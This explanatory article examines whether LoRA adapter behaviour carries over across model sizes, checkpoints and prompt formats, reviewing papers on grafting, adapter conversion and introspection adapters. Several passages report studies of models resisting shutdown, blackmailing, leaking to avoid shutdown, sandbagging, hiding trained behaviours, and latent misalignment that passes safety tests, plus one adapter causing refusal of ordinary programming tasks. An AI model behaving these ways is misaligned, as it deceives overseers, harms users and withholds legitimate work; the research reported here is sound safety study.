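# Whether adapter-trained behaviour transfers across model sizes and prompt formats

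## What is an adapter, and what would it mean for its behaviour to transfer?

A language model is a program that continues text, and what it writes depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights through a very long round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round on chosen examples, used to teach the model a task or a manner, such as writing headlines in a newspaper's style, refusing certain requests, or asking for clarification instead of guessing. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the original model, which is called the base model. Fine-tuning with an adapter changes only these extra weights and leaves the base model's weights as they were.

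Researchers with modest hardware often train an adapter on a small open model, using one prompt format, and report that the model has learned the behaviour. Readers then want to know whether the result holds for a model ten times the size, or for the same model inside a product that wraps every request in JSON. These questions need different experiments, but people often use "transfer" for both without distinguishing them.

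Adapters became popular because they take far less storage than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight and so produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (trainable numbers, nearly all of them weights). One copy takes 350 GB, so a hundred tasks would take about 35 TB. With a small adapter, each task needed 35 MB, so a hundred adapters and the one shared model took up about 354 GB. Adapters' smaller requirements now also make it possible to train on far larger models. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes adapter training on a model with a trillion parameters and discusses the possibility of millions of personal adapters sharing one base model.

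### The arithmetic of LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest adapter. Most of a language model consists of weight matrices, each of which multiplies one list of numbers and passes on another. LoRA leaves such a matrix alone and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W$ is the frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The experimenter chooses the rank $r$, a small whole number, before training. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ keeps the best learning rate (the size of each training step) roughly the same whatever the rank. Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with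 zeros, so $BA$ starts at zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

Full fine-tuning would train all 16,777,216 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters, so the adapter trains 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% as many. However, $BA$ can shift the matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

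LoRA saves less computation than storage. For a square matrix of width $N$, Thinking Machines Lab counts $3N^2$ multiplications per token in full fine-tuning: $N^2$ to run the model forwards, $N^2$ to pass the error back, and $N^2$ to compute the change to $W$. LoRA drops the last $N^2$ and adds $6Nr$ for the two thin matrices. In the example, it needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

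A complete adapter repeats the construction for many matrices in many layers. The rank-16 adapters of *MarineSparkLM-4B* (2026), a model for marine engineering, cover seven matrices in each layer and have 33,030,144 trainable parameters, equal to 0.81% of the base model's parameters. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 MB.

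These shapes tie an adapter to its base model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a width (the length of the list of numbers passed from layer to layer) of 4,096 for the 8-billion-parameter model (8B) and 8,192 for the 70B model. An adapter trained on the 8B model has an $A$ with 4,096 columns, so it cannot multiply the 8,192 numbers that reach a layer of the 70B model. Its $BA$ is 4,096 by 4,096, so it also cannot be added to the larger model's 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. The 8B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, so 48 layers would have no adapter even if every shape matched. Researchers have devised ways to convert an adapter from one model to another, but conversion is a separate step that can fail on its own. When a paper reports that a behaviour "also appears at 70B", the researchers have usually trained a second adapter on that model.

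### What counts as a prompt format

A model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The prompt format is the layout of that sequence apart from its content. JSON and XML, two notations that programs use to exchange data, are common layouts. The same request can look like this:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain sentence | Book a table at Rosa's for Friday at eight. |
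| JSON | `{"request": "Book a table at Rosa's for Friday at eight."}` |
| XML | `<request>Book a table at Rosa's for Friday at eight.</request>` |
| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the sentence, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn |

All four rows contain the same sentence. It leaves out the number of people, so the sensible reply in every row is to ask. The surrounding tokens differ between rows, which changes the numbers that reach every layer and every adapter matrix.

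The chat template is easy to forget because software adds it out of the user's sight. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base. One encloses the user's message in instruction markers, and the other labels each speaker by role. According to the guide, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. So even a "plain" prompt to a chat model normally has a format.

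Tool use adds further layouts, since a model that can call a calculator or a booking system needs a description of each tool and a syntax for calling it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) wrote tool descriptions in JSON, XML and Markdown and tool calls in JSON, XML and typed XML, and trained on all nine combinations. Early versions of its more compact layouts left out or distorted parts of the original JSON descriptions. An experimenter who made the same mistake would record a failure of the adapter, even though the request no longer contained the same information.

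### Three claims under one word

Suppose a team uses plain sentences to train an adapter on the 8B Llama model, so that the model asks for a missing detail instead of guessing. The adapter works, and the team wants to say that the behaviour transfers.

They might use the same examples and training method to train a new adapter on the 70B model. If the 70B model then asks about missing details, that is recipe transfer. The result supports the claim that somebody who repeats the training at the other size, with the same data and method, can expect the behaviour. The second experiment didn't use the original adapter's weights, so it supports no claim about that adapter.

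In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained four separate adapters to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs towards one author's style, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B. All four were trained on that author's papers with the same rank-8 recipe. Their composite scores fell between 0.689 and 0.695 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that adapters trained with this recipe score about equally well at these four sizes, for one author and one model family.

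"The same recipe" is ambiguous, though. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best learning rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that it depends on the model's width. Keeping the rate fixed therefore repeats the recipe exactly but may suit one of the models badly. Adjusting the rate avoids this problem but changes the recipe. Chakravorty kept one configuration throughout. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models afresh on insecure code and chose a rate for each. Both choices seem defensible, but they test slightly different claims.

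Weight transfer is the more literal idea. The team would attach the 8B adapter itself to another model, either directly (say, to a newer version of the 8B model) or after converting it to fit the shapes of the 70B model. If this worked, it would show that the adapter's trained weights encode something the second model can use without new training. Ordinary software makes people less likely to try this by accident. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that a saved adapter comes with a configuration file that identifies its base model, and that the library loads that model first.

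An adapter will load on a different model if the shapes agree, but that is little evidence that its behaviour will transfer. Chen and colleagues copied film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture and retrained weights. Accuracy fell 7.2 percentage points below that of the old adapted model, 18 of 19 users got worse results, and 23% of the previously correct answers changed. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between $BA$ and the inputs that each layer now received. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained safety adapters on pretrained models without chat training, then attached them to the chat-trained versions. The results differed little from those of adapters trained directly on the chat models, although the directly trained ones held up better against attacks spread over several turns. Both experiments moved adapters between models of the same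 size, which is easier than moving them between sizes.

To test format transfer, the team would keep the 8B model and its adapter and change only the prompt's format, for instance from plain sentences to JSON. If the model still generates a question about the missing detail, the behaviour has transferred to that format in the 8B model, but the test would not show whether it transfers to the 70B model.

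The same weights can behave very differently under two prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that used LoRA to train DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, on insecure code mixed with harmless examples. Under the standard test prompts, the resulting models looked well behaved at every mixing proportion. Under a system prompt about coding (a standing instruction placed before the user's message), they gave harmful answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A coding instruction changes content as well as layout, so this is not a pure test of format, but it does show that testing with only one kind of prompt can miss harmful behaviour.

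An experiment can also combine these changes, which makes its result hard to interpret. If the team trains a new adapter at 70B, tests it only in JSON and sees no clarifying questions, either the model size or the JSON format could be the cause.

### Lift

Suppose the new 70B adapter works, and the model responds to 80% of test requests with questions about missing details. If the model does this for 75% of requests without the adapter, the adapter has added five percentage points.

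Lift is the rate of a behaviour with the adapter minus the rate without it, on the same model and the same prompts. If an adapter raises the rate from 10% to 60% on an 8B model and from 75% to 80% on a 70B model, its lift is 50 points on the first and 5 on the second. A paper that reported only the rates with the adapter would give the impression that the adapter had more effect on the larger model. Lift also has a weakness, because a model that already shows the behaviour 75% of the time can gain at most 25 points. A small lift may mean that the training failed or that there was little left to teach, and readers need both underlying rates to tell which.

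In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted unusual behaviours in Qwen3 models and trained a further adapter to make the models describe those behaviours when asked. With that adapter, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6B to 77.3% at 14B. Without it, the rate stayed under 10% at every size. The adapter therefore raised the rate by at most 37.7 points for the smallest model and by more than 67 for the largest, so the growth cannot be explained by larger models already describing their behaviours more often without it.

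The rate without the adapter also needs measuring again in each format. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) put the same questions to 44 models in ordinary chat and then with one added line asking for the answer in JSON, XML, YAML, CSV or square brackets. Structured output made the answers less varied, with no adapter involved. *The Format Tax* (2026) also compares each of its four formats with a freeform baseline on the same tasks. Both papers vary the form of the answer, which is only part of a prompt's format, but the same reasoning applies to testing adapters. Subtracting a plain-text base rate from a JSON result mixes the adapter's effect with that of JSON.

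Sometimes the adapted model should be compared with another fine-tuned model rather than the untouched base model. Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to know what insecure code in particular does to a model, but almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little. They therefore trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured the difference between the two. That difference isolates the effect of the insecure examples, whereas lift measures everything the adapter did.

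### Seeds, held-out tests and chance

A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, which in LoRA include the starting values of $A$ and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times on Greek reasoning data, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, including some they had spent weeks interpreting.

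A held-out test uses only items that were not in the training data. This takes care when the data include near-copies. Chakravorty paired each of his 487 original paragraphs with three machine-written variants. A random split would have put one variant of a paragraph in training and another in the test, so the adapter would already have seen the right answer. He split by paragraph instead, and kept 73 paragraphs with all their variants for the test.

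A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Drawing a different hundred questions would typically move either score by about five, so chance could easily explain the gap of two. Both Wang and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommend comparing the models question by question, which lets a test detect smaller differences. On a coding test of 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant when the two scores are treated as unrelated, 8 when the answers are paired, and 2 to 4 when the experimenter also averages over repeated answers. Measurements of lift can use pairing without extra runs, since the same prompts already go to the model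 with and without its adapter.

A significance test over questions does not account for variation between training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code with two seeds. The difference from the secure-code control was 0.99 with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the second, which was (p < 0.001). If they had run only one seed, their conclusion about the 70B model would have depended on which one they picked.

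## Can a trained adapter be moved to another model?

A LoRA adapter adds $BAx$, times a constant, to a layer's output, where $x$ is the layer's input vector. Training fits $A$ and $B$ to the values of $x$ that one model produces. A second model produces different values, so the same $BA$ makes a different correction, even if every matrix has the right shape. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that attaching an adapter to a new model does not preserve what the adapter learned.

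If they are right, weight transfer should work best between models whose layers produce similar outputs. The obvious candidates are a pretrained checkpoint (the weights saved before chat training) and the instruct version the developer trained from it.

### From a pretrained-only checkpoint to its instruct version

In September 2026, *Constitutional adapters* reported such a move for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of up to 8B. The researchers trained rank-4 adapters on about 18,000 synthetic advice conversations and stories in which an AI acts on the values in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They did not train the adapters further after the move. They also trained a control adapter on similar documents about careful work, without the values content. Subtracting the control's $BA$ from the main adapter's $BA$ left a correction with less of the documents' general style.

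On the instruct version of Qwen3.5-4B, the subtracted adapter raised the model's resistance to multi-turn harmful requests by about 30 percentage points. It also nearly eliminated leaks in simulated office scenarios, where the model acted as an email agent and could disclose embarrassing information to prevent its own shutdown. These are changes in behaviour rather than in test accuracy, and their size depends heavily on the training seed. On one multi-turn test, three seeds gave increases of 28.5, 32.4 and 47.8 points.

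Adapters trained directly on the instruct versions gave much the same results as transferred ones, except on the multi-turn tests, where they did better, most clearly for Qwen. The transferred adapters often did less damage to other abilities. For example, the directly trained Qwen adapter often made the model refuse ordinary programming tasks. Neither method was consistently better on alignment tests.

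Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this operation grafting (it has nothing to do with the method named GRAFT) and tried it on much larger models. They trained adapters on invented news articles, company reports and similar documents that describe an AI with an unusual trait, such as promoting itself or favouring animal welfare. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ be a model's weights before and after chat training, and $\Delta$ the adapter's change. The grafted model is then

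$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The equation suggests that grafting is worth trying, because its right-hand side looks like a model that learned from the documents first and then went through its usual chat training. But grafting may not work, because chat training would have changed the weights differently if the documents had come first.

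The experiments compared grafting with training directly on the instruct version. The table gives averages over four traits. Belief is the probability, in percent, that the model assigns to the invented companies and products in the documents being real. Behaviour is a score from 0 to 100 that another language model gave to the answers to 200 prompts.

| Model and measure | No adapter | Trained on the instruct version | Grafted |
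|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, belief | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, behaviour | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

The grafted adapter transferred the beliefs completely but the behaviour only partly. On Qwen, it raised the behaviour score by 29.1 points, or 80% of the 36.4-point gain from direct training. On Llama, it raised the score by 15.3 points, or 32% of the 47.4-point gain. An experimenter who only asked the 70B model whether the invented companies existed would have concluded that the transfer was perfect. The gap on Llama shrank to 2.1 points after a second round of training on chat transcripts, but by then the adapted model had itself received new training.

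Grafting had milder side effects than training the instruct version directly, which blurred the line between fact and fiction well beyond the subject of the documents. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real with no adapter, 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting. Part of this difference could come from grafting having a weaker effect. But in a separate experiment with false facts, Nutter and colleagues stopped the direct training early, when it had installed the false beliefs about as strongly as the graft (84.2 against 81.8). The directly trained model still scored 66.3 on general capability, compared with 78.1 for the grafted model and 78.9 for the original.

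One adapter can also work on several later checkpoints. Nutter and colleagues trained an animal-welfare adapter on OLMo-3-32B before the model's chat training, then attached it to every later checkpoint they tested on both the Instruct and Think (reasoning) branches. On the final Think checkpoint, its behaviour score was 51.0, compared with 55.1 for an adapter trained directly on that checkpoint. On the final Instruct checkpoint, the corresponding scores were 42.4 and 57.0. They also grafted the same trait onto DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284B model, and this affected behaviour about as much as direct training did, but the experiment covered only one trait and one seed.

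The difference between any two sets of weights can be added to a third, so grafting does not require an adapter. On a 120B Nemotron model, Nutter and colleagues took the weight change from training on constitutional documents before chat training and added it to a version that had completed supervised chat training without the documents. In a test scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the version without the documents did so in 37% of runs, the grafted version in 1.2%, and a model trained on the documents and then on chat in 31.5%. The graft reduced blackmail far more than the ordinary training sequence it was supposed to imitate, so it would be a poor guide to how much the documents help in normal training.

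### An adapter that seemed to do nothing

The most worrying result in the same paper concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Nutter and colleagues used two sets of chat conversations, one with bad medical advice and one with risky financial advice. Adapters trained directly on the instruct version of Qwen3-14B produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.0% of the time with the medical data and 17.0% with the financial data. Adapters trained on the pretrained-only checkpoint with the same data and chat template, then grafted, produced them 0.13% of the time with the medical data (about 3 answers in 2,400) and 0.0% with the financial data.

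The grafted adapters' weights still contained the behaviour. When the researchers multiplied the grafted medical adapter's correction by 3, the rate rose to 15.8%, and multiplying the financial adapter's by 2.5 gave 12.2%. The answers remained mostly coherent at these strengths, whereas the directly trained medical adapter fell below 80% coherence at only 1.25 times its normal strength. Undertraining doesn't seem to explain why the behaviour didn't appear at normal strength, since the grafted financial adapter's $B$ was slightly larger than that of the directly trained one, and tripling the training didn't bring the behaviour out. Both grafted adapters would have passed a safety test at normal strength.

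Nutter and colleagues say they have seen this mismatch only with chat data. That is hard to reconcile with the constitutional adapters, which worked at normal strength although part of their training data was in chat form. Several differences between the projects might explain this. The constitutional data also included stories, and training covered all the text except system prompts, while the bad-advice adapters were trained only on the assistant's replies. No experiment has yet tested which of these differences matters. If a chat-trained adapter has no effect after grafting, it is worth testing at higher strengths before concluding that the behaviour failed to transfer.

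### The same shape is not enough

A checkpoint shares most of its training with its instruct version, but may share very little with a model that only has the same architecture. Reusing an adapter can be a problem even after an update to the same model. *ReLoRA* (2026) warns that PortLLM, which reuses old adapters unchanged as patches for an updated model, saves computation but may miss how the update interacts with the task.

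Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain why moving an adapter between separately pretrained models is so much harder. A network's internal units have no natural order. Reordering the units in an attention layer or flipping their signs doesn't change what the model computes, as long as the neighbouring matrices are adjusted to match. Nothing therefore makes two training runs number their units the same way, and an adapter's entries depend on that numbering. If the order and signs are random, the cosine between two models' adapters for the same task should be close to zero (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). For a 12-layer model with 12 attention heads per layer, its calculated typical size is at most about 0.0074.

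The experiments tested image classification with seven CLIP models, which relate images to text. Attaching the sum of the adapters from different models to each model gave nearly the same mean accuracy as using each model's own adapter. This suggests that adding an adapter from a different model with the same shape had little effect on accuracy.

To try to correct the mismatch, Dinh and colleagues run the same text through Qwen2.5-7B and its vision-language relative Qwen2.5-VL-7B, record each layer's inputs, and fit a matrix $T$ that turns the second model's inputs into approximations of the first's. Replacing $A$ with $AT^\top$ then gives the old adapter inputs similar to those it was trained on. They train the resulting adapter on the new task while holding $T$ fixed. It beat a randomly initialised adapter on most of the tasks tested, which is evidence that starting from the old weights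 helps training. Transferring a finished adapter without training was not their stated aim.

### Cross-LoRA: converting an adapter to a new shape

None of this helps the team from the previous section, whose 8B adapter does not fit the matrices of the 70B model. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert an adapter without data or training. It uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction in the input, scales it, and sends it to one direction in the output. The pieces are ordered by how strongly they scale.

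The conversion begins with the frozen matrices of the source model, $W_s$, and the target model, $W_t$, and keeps only the $r$ strongest pieces of each (320 in the experiments):

$$W_s \approx U_s\Sigma_sV_s^\top, \qquad W_t \approx U_t\Sigma_tV_t^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are output directions, the columns of $V$ are input directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the scales. Next comes the alignment. Cross-LoRA looks for the matrix $P_U$ that brings the source's output directions as close as possible to the target's, by minimising the sum of squared differences between $P_UU_s$ and $U_t$. It does the same for the input directions and calls the aligned versions $\tilde U_s$ and $\tilde V_s$. Finally, it projects the adapter's change $\Delta W_s$ into the aligned directions:

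$$\Delta W_t = \tilde U_s(\tilde U_s^\top \Delta W_s \tilde V_s)\tilde V_s^\top$$

As printed, this last formula works only if the two models' matrices have the same shape, because $\tilde U_s$ already has the target's number of rows and cannot multiply a $\Delta W_s$ of a different size. Using the original $U_s$ and $V_s$ inside the brackets fixes the mismatch. For the Llama example, the brackets would then contain a 320 by 320 summary of the 4,096 by 4,096 change, and the outer factors would expand it to 8,192 by 8,192. The algorithm also matches matrices by name and skips any without a partner, so 48 of the 70B model's 80 layers would still receive no update.

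A perfect fit in the alignment step is not evidence that two models are related, because nothing restricts $P_U$, and the choice $P_U = U_tU_s^\top$ makes the two sets of directions match exactly for any two models. In the version for unequal shapes, the conversion pairs the source's strongest direction with the target's strongest, the second with the second, and so on, without checking that paired directions have the same function.

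The truncation is also questionable, because the adapter's change may lie mostly in the discarded directions. Xia and colleagues argue that 320 pieces lose almost nothing, since they hold over 99% of the "energy" (the sum of squared entries) of a base matrix, but this figure describes only $W_s$, not the adapter's change. *DART* (2026), which presents a conversion method for video models, warns that keeping an adapter's rank or energy does not establish that its effect survives.

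Cross-LoRA builds on *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025), an image method that avoids the truncation problem. Its adapter can only rescale the base model's strongest directions, so no part of the adapter lies outside them. In a test that moved a drawing style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a slimmed-down relative, the transferred adapter scored 0.307 for image quality, compared with 0.296 for one trained directly on that model. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA did much worse after the same move, scoring 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained directly. Nearly all of the paper's evidence concerns image style within a model family. Its one language test moved an adapter between two checkpoints of TinyLlama.

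### Are Cross-LoRA's gains real?

Xia and colleagues tested four models of 1.5B to 3B on multiple-choice questions. They report the following changes for some of the pairs, averaged over two sets of school science questions (ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy) and OpenBookQA, another science test:

| Adapter trained on | Moved to | Change in accuracy relative to no adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | +2.63% |
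| Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | +1.66% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | +0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | −0.20% |

These are relative changes, and in percentage points they are even smaller. The best result, a 5.26% gain for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, is a rise from 71.4% to 75.2% correct, or 3.8 points. The main results cover four models on four tests, and 14 of the 16 gains are below one point.

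ARC-Challenge has about 1,000 test questions. At an accuracy near 70%, two independent scores must differ by about four points to be significant at the 5% level. The Gemma result is borderline, and the next best, 2.3 points for LLaMA, is too small. Comparing the answers question by question might show that these differences are significant, but the results are reported only as single accuracies without error bars. For LLaMA on ARC-Easy, crudely resizing the adapter gave 83.2% and the full method gave 83.3%.

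Xia and colleagues emphasise that the average gain from transferred adapters, 0.848%, is close to the 0.976% from adapters trained directly on the target model. A plain average of the 16 results in their main table shows a wider gap, with gains of 0.67% for transferred adapters and 1.32% for directly trained ones. By either measure, the directly trained adapters barely improved the models, so there was little improvement for a transfer to preserve.

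Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, a rival method from a company research group, provides a harder test. On 14 multiple-choice tasks, training an adapter on Qwen3-8B raised average accuracy from 66.7% to 79.5%. An adapter moved to that model with Ramp's own version of Cross-LoRA reached only 68.5%. Ramp summarises this as recovered lift:

$$\text{recovered lift} = \frac{\text{transferred} - \text{no adapter}}{\text{trained on target} - \text{no adapter}} = \frac{68.5 - 66.7}{79.5 - 66.7} \approx 14\%$$

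Earlier work often reported retention, which is the transferred accuracy divided by the trained accuracy. Here retention is 68.5/79.5, or 86%, but most of that comes from what the model could do without an adapter. The 14% figure also calls for some caution, because Ramp was testing a competing method and aligned the models' activations instead of following the original procedure exactly. It is still better evidence than the original tests, because there was a substantial effect to transfer and Ramp averaged over three seeds.

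PorTAL recovered about 98% of the lift on Qwen3-8B and 94% on Gemma-3-4B. It learns a compact description of each task on two smaller Qwen models, along with a network that turns the description into an adapter. For a new model, it keeps the description and most of the network, and trains a thin connecting layer on up to 2,000 examples per task. Ramp Labs found that about 500 examples per task were enough to match an ordinary adapter trained on 1,000. The method still requires task data and training on the new model.

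### Trans-LoRA: teaching a new adapter with the old one

An older method trains a new adapter instead of converting the old one's weights. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) is designed for a cloud company that must replace a base model after its customers' training data are gone. While the data still exist, the company trains the customer's adapter and also a discriminator, a second adapter that learns to tell real questions from machine-written ones. The new model later writes questions modelled on five saved examples, and the discriminator filters out those it recognises as synthetic. The old model, with its old adapter, answers the rest, and a new adapter on the new model learns to match those answers.

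On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-13B scored 37.9% with no adapter and 43.4% with an adapter trained on answers from an adapted 7B model, which scored 43.3%. The 13B model's score depended a good deal on which questions were used for training. It was 42.0% without the discriminator, 39.8% with only the five saved examples, and 37.3% with random Wikipedia text, slightly worse than with no adapter. The main tables don't include a 13B adapter trained on the original data, so it is unclear how much accuracy a customer would lose without those data.

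Trans-LoRA is closer to recipe transfer than to weight transfer, since none of the numbers in the old $A$ and $B$ enter the new adapter. Wang and colleagues also used a LoRA adapter to teach prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors and has no $A$ or $B$, and it worked about as well. Only a set of questions and answers passes between the models. If a behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances and the synthetic questions never create them, the new adapter has no examples of that behaviour to learn from.

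Chen and colleagues also use the old adapted model to train a new adapter when a phone moves to a new generation of base model. Their new model has fewer layers, and three quarters of those layers use a different kind of attention with different matrices. Much of the old adapter therefore has no counterpart in the new model to be converted to.

### Where this leaves behaviour

Moving an adapter's weights to transfer behaviour, as opposed to correct answers, has good support only between a pretrained-only checkpoint and later versions of the same model. Even there, the behaviour can weaken by two thirds, or vanish until someone increases the adapter's scaling. Between models of different shapes, the language-model results all measure accuracy on tasks with right answers. The methods that did well on those tasks trained something on the new model. Cross-LoRA did not, but it has been tried only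 on small models, and most of its gains are too small to distinguish from chance. A team that wants its 70B model to ask about missing details would do better to keep the training data and train a second adapter on the 70B model.

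## Does the same training produce the same behaviour in a larger model?

Training a second adapter on the larger model avoids mismatched shapes, but it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Chakravorty's style adapters scored almost the same at four model sizes. In other experiments, the effect grew or shrank as model size increased. In one case, models of every size learned the trained task, but a useful by-product appeared only in the largest. All the experiments below test recipe transfer.

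### Introspection adapters

The clearest growth with size comes from Shenoy and colleagues, whose introspection adapters make a model describe behaviours that earlier training gave it. The design uses two sets of adapters. The researchers first make many copies of one base model and give each copy its own adapter, which implants a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or bringing up tidal pools in any context. They then train one further adapter, the introspection adapter, across all the copies. For copy $i$, each matrix is effectively

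$$W_i' = W + \Delta_i + \Delta_{\text{IA}}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the correction that implants the behaviour and $\Delta_{\text{IA}}$ is the shared introspection adapter. Only $\Delta_{\text{IA}}$ changes in this second round. The training prompts are general questions, for instance whether the model has unusual characteristics that show only on certain prompts, and the target answer is a true description of that copy's behaviour. For the test, the researchers attach the adapter to copies whose behaviours it never saw in training.

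The experiment used the same five categories of behaviour at three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B, 4B and 14B), and correct descriptions rose from 37.7% to 77.3% across those sizes. Part of the rise may have come from the larger copies learning the implanted behaviours more thoroughly, which would give the adapter more to describe. At 14B, leaving out training copies that never showed their implanted behaviour made no significant difference to the adapter. This reduces the concern somewhat but doesn't rule it out for the 0.6B copies.

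The variety of the training data mattered about as much as size. Still on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on one, three, five or seven categories of behaviour, with several different combinations for each of the smaller numbers. Correct descriptions of held-out behaviours rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. That is a gain of 44 points, compared with 40 points from making the model 23 times larger. (The 14B model scored higher in the size comparison with only five categories. The two experiments used different mixtures of categories, so their absolute rates don't belong on one scale.)

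Results are much weaker for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as favouring one country's interests, that were also trained not to confess them. The 14B adapter's rate of correct descriptions on these models rose from 1.9% when it was trained on one category of behaviour to 10.0% with five, and then stopped rising. The three-size comparison used held-out behaviours from the trained categories, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would do better on unfamiliar ones.

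Shenoy and colleagues consider size the most important of their changes to an earlier method, and they used Llama-3.3-70B for most of their main experiments. Their 70B results give this view some support. On the AuditBench models with misaligned behaviours, 70B adapters averaged 40.5% when their training left out harmless personas and 25.6% when it included them. Both figures are well above 10%, but the 14B experiment used a different model family, different training categories and a different selection of test models. Measuring how much of the difference comes from size would require a smaller Llama model trained and tested in the same way.

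### How small can the adapter be?

Results from the same project suggest why size might help. The full introspection adapter has rank 16 and covers every layer. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even a bias vector, which adds the same list of numbers to one layer's output for every input, raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the baseline.

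A change this small can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already in the model and that the adapter mainly helps the model put it into words. If so, a larger model may do better because it has more information to express. Shenoy and colleagues also expect the gap between the tiny adapters and the full one to narrow as base models improve, but they compared the tiny adapters at only one model size.

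The adapters also produce many false reports. They tend to describe behaviours from their training even when attached to a model that lacks them, especially the original base model. One test used two 70B models that other researchers had trained to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The adapter's answers mentioned some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time on those two models, and 15.8% of the time on similar models that didn't sandbag. So a higher rate of correct descriptions in a larger model isn't enough to show that its descriptions are more trustworthy without also counting the false reports at each size.

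### Do side effects recur in other models?

Any single behaviour might happen to suit one model and not another. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley avoid this problem in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) by testing 6,575 small datasets. Each dataset has about 150 questions and answers, most of them ordinary-looking. Training on it makes a model show one of eight behaviours more often, although the data don't openly demonstrate that behaviour. The eight include writing as if from the nineteenth century, resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and threatening the user.

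Every dataset had already passed a test on Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers then used the same rank-16 recipe to train five other models on each one: Llama-3.2 at 1B and 3B, and Qwen3 at 4B, 8B and 14B. For 72% of the datasets, the side effect appeared in all five. It appeared in Qwen3-14B for 82% and in the Llama models for more than 90%. The side effect therefore seems to have transferred more reliably to another model family than to a model eight times the size, although the two Llama models are both small.

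These figures depend on how Ye and colleagues define transfer. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. They counted a dataset as transferring if the average score after training was above the 95% confidence interval for the same model without training. A small effect could therefore count as transfer, even if the effect was larger in the 1.7B model.

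In the earlier example, training lifted an 8B model from 10% to 60% and a 70B model from 75% to 80%. If the confidence interval for the untrained 70B model ran from 71% to 79%, both results would count as transfer under this rule. The 72% figure is evidence that the training usually pushes other models in the same direction, but it doesn't measure how far.

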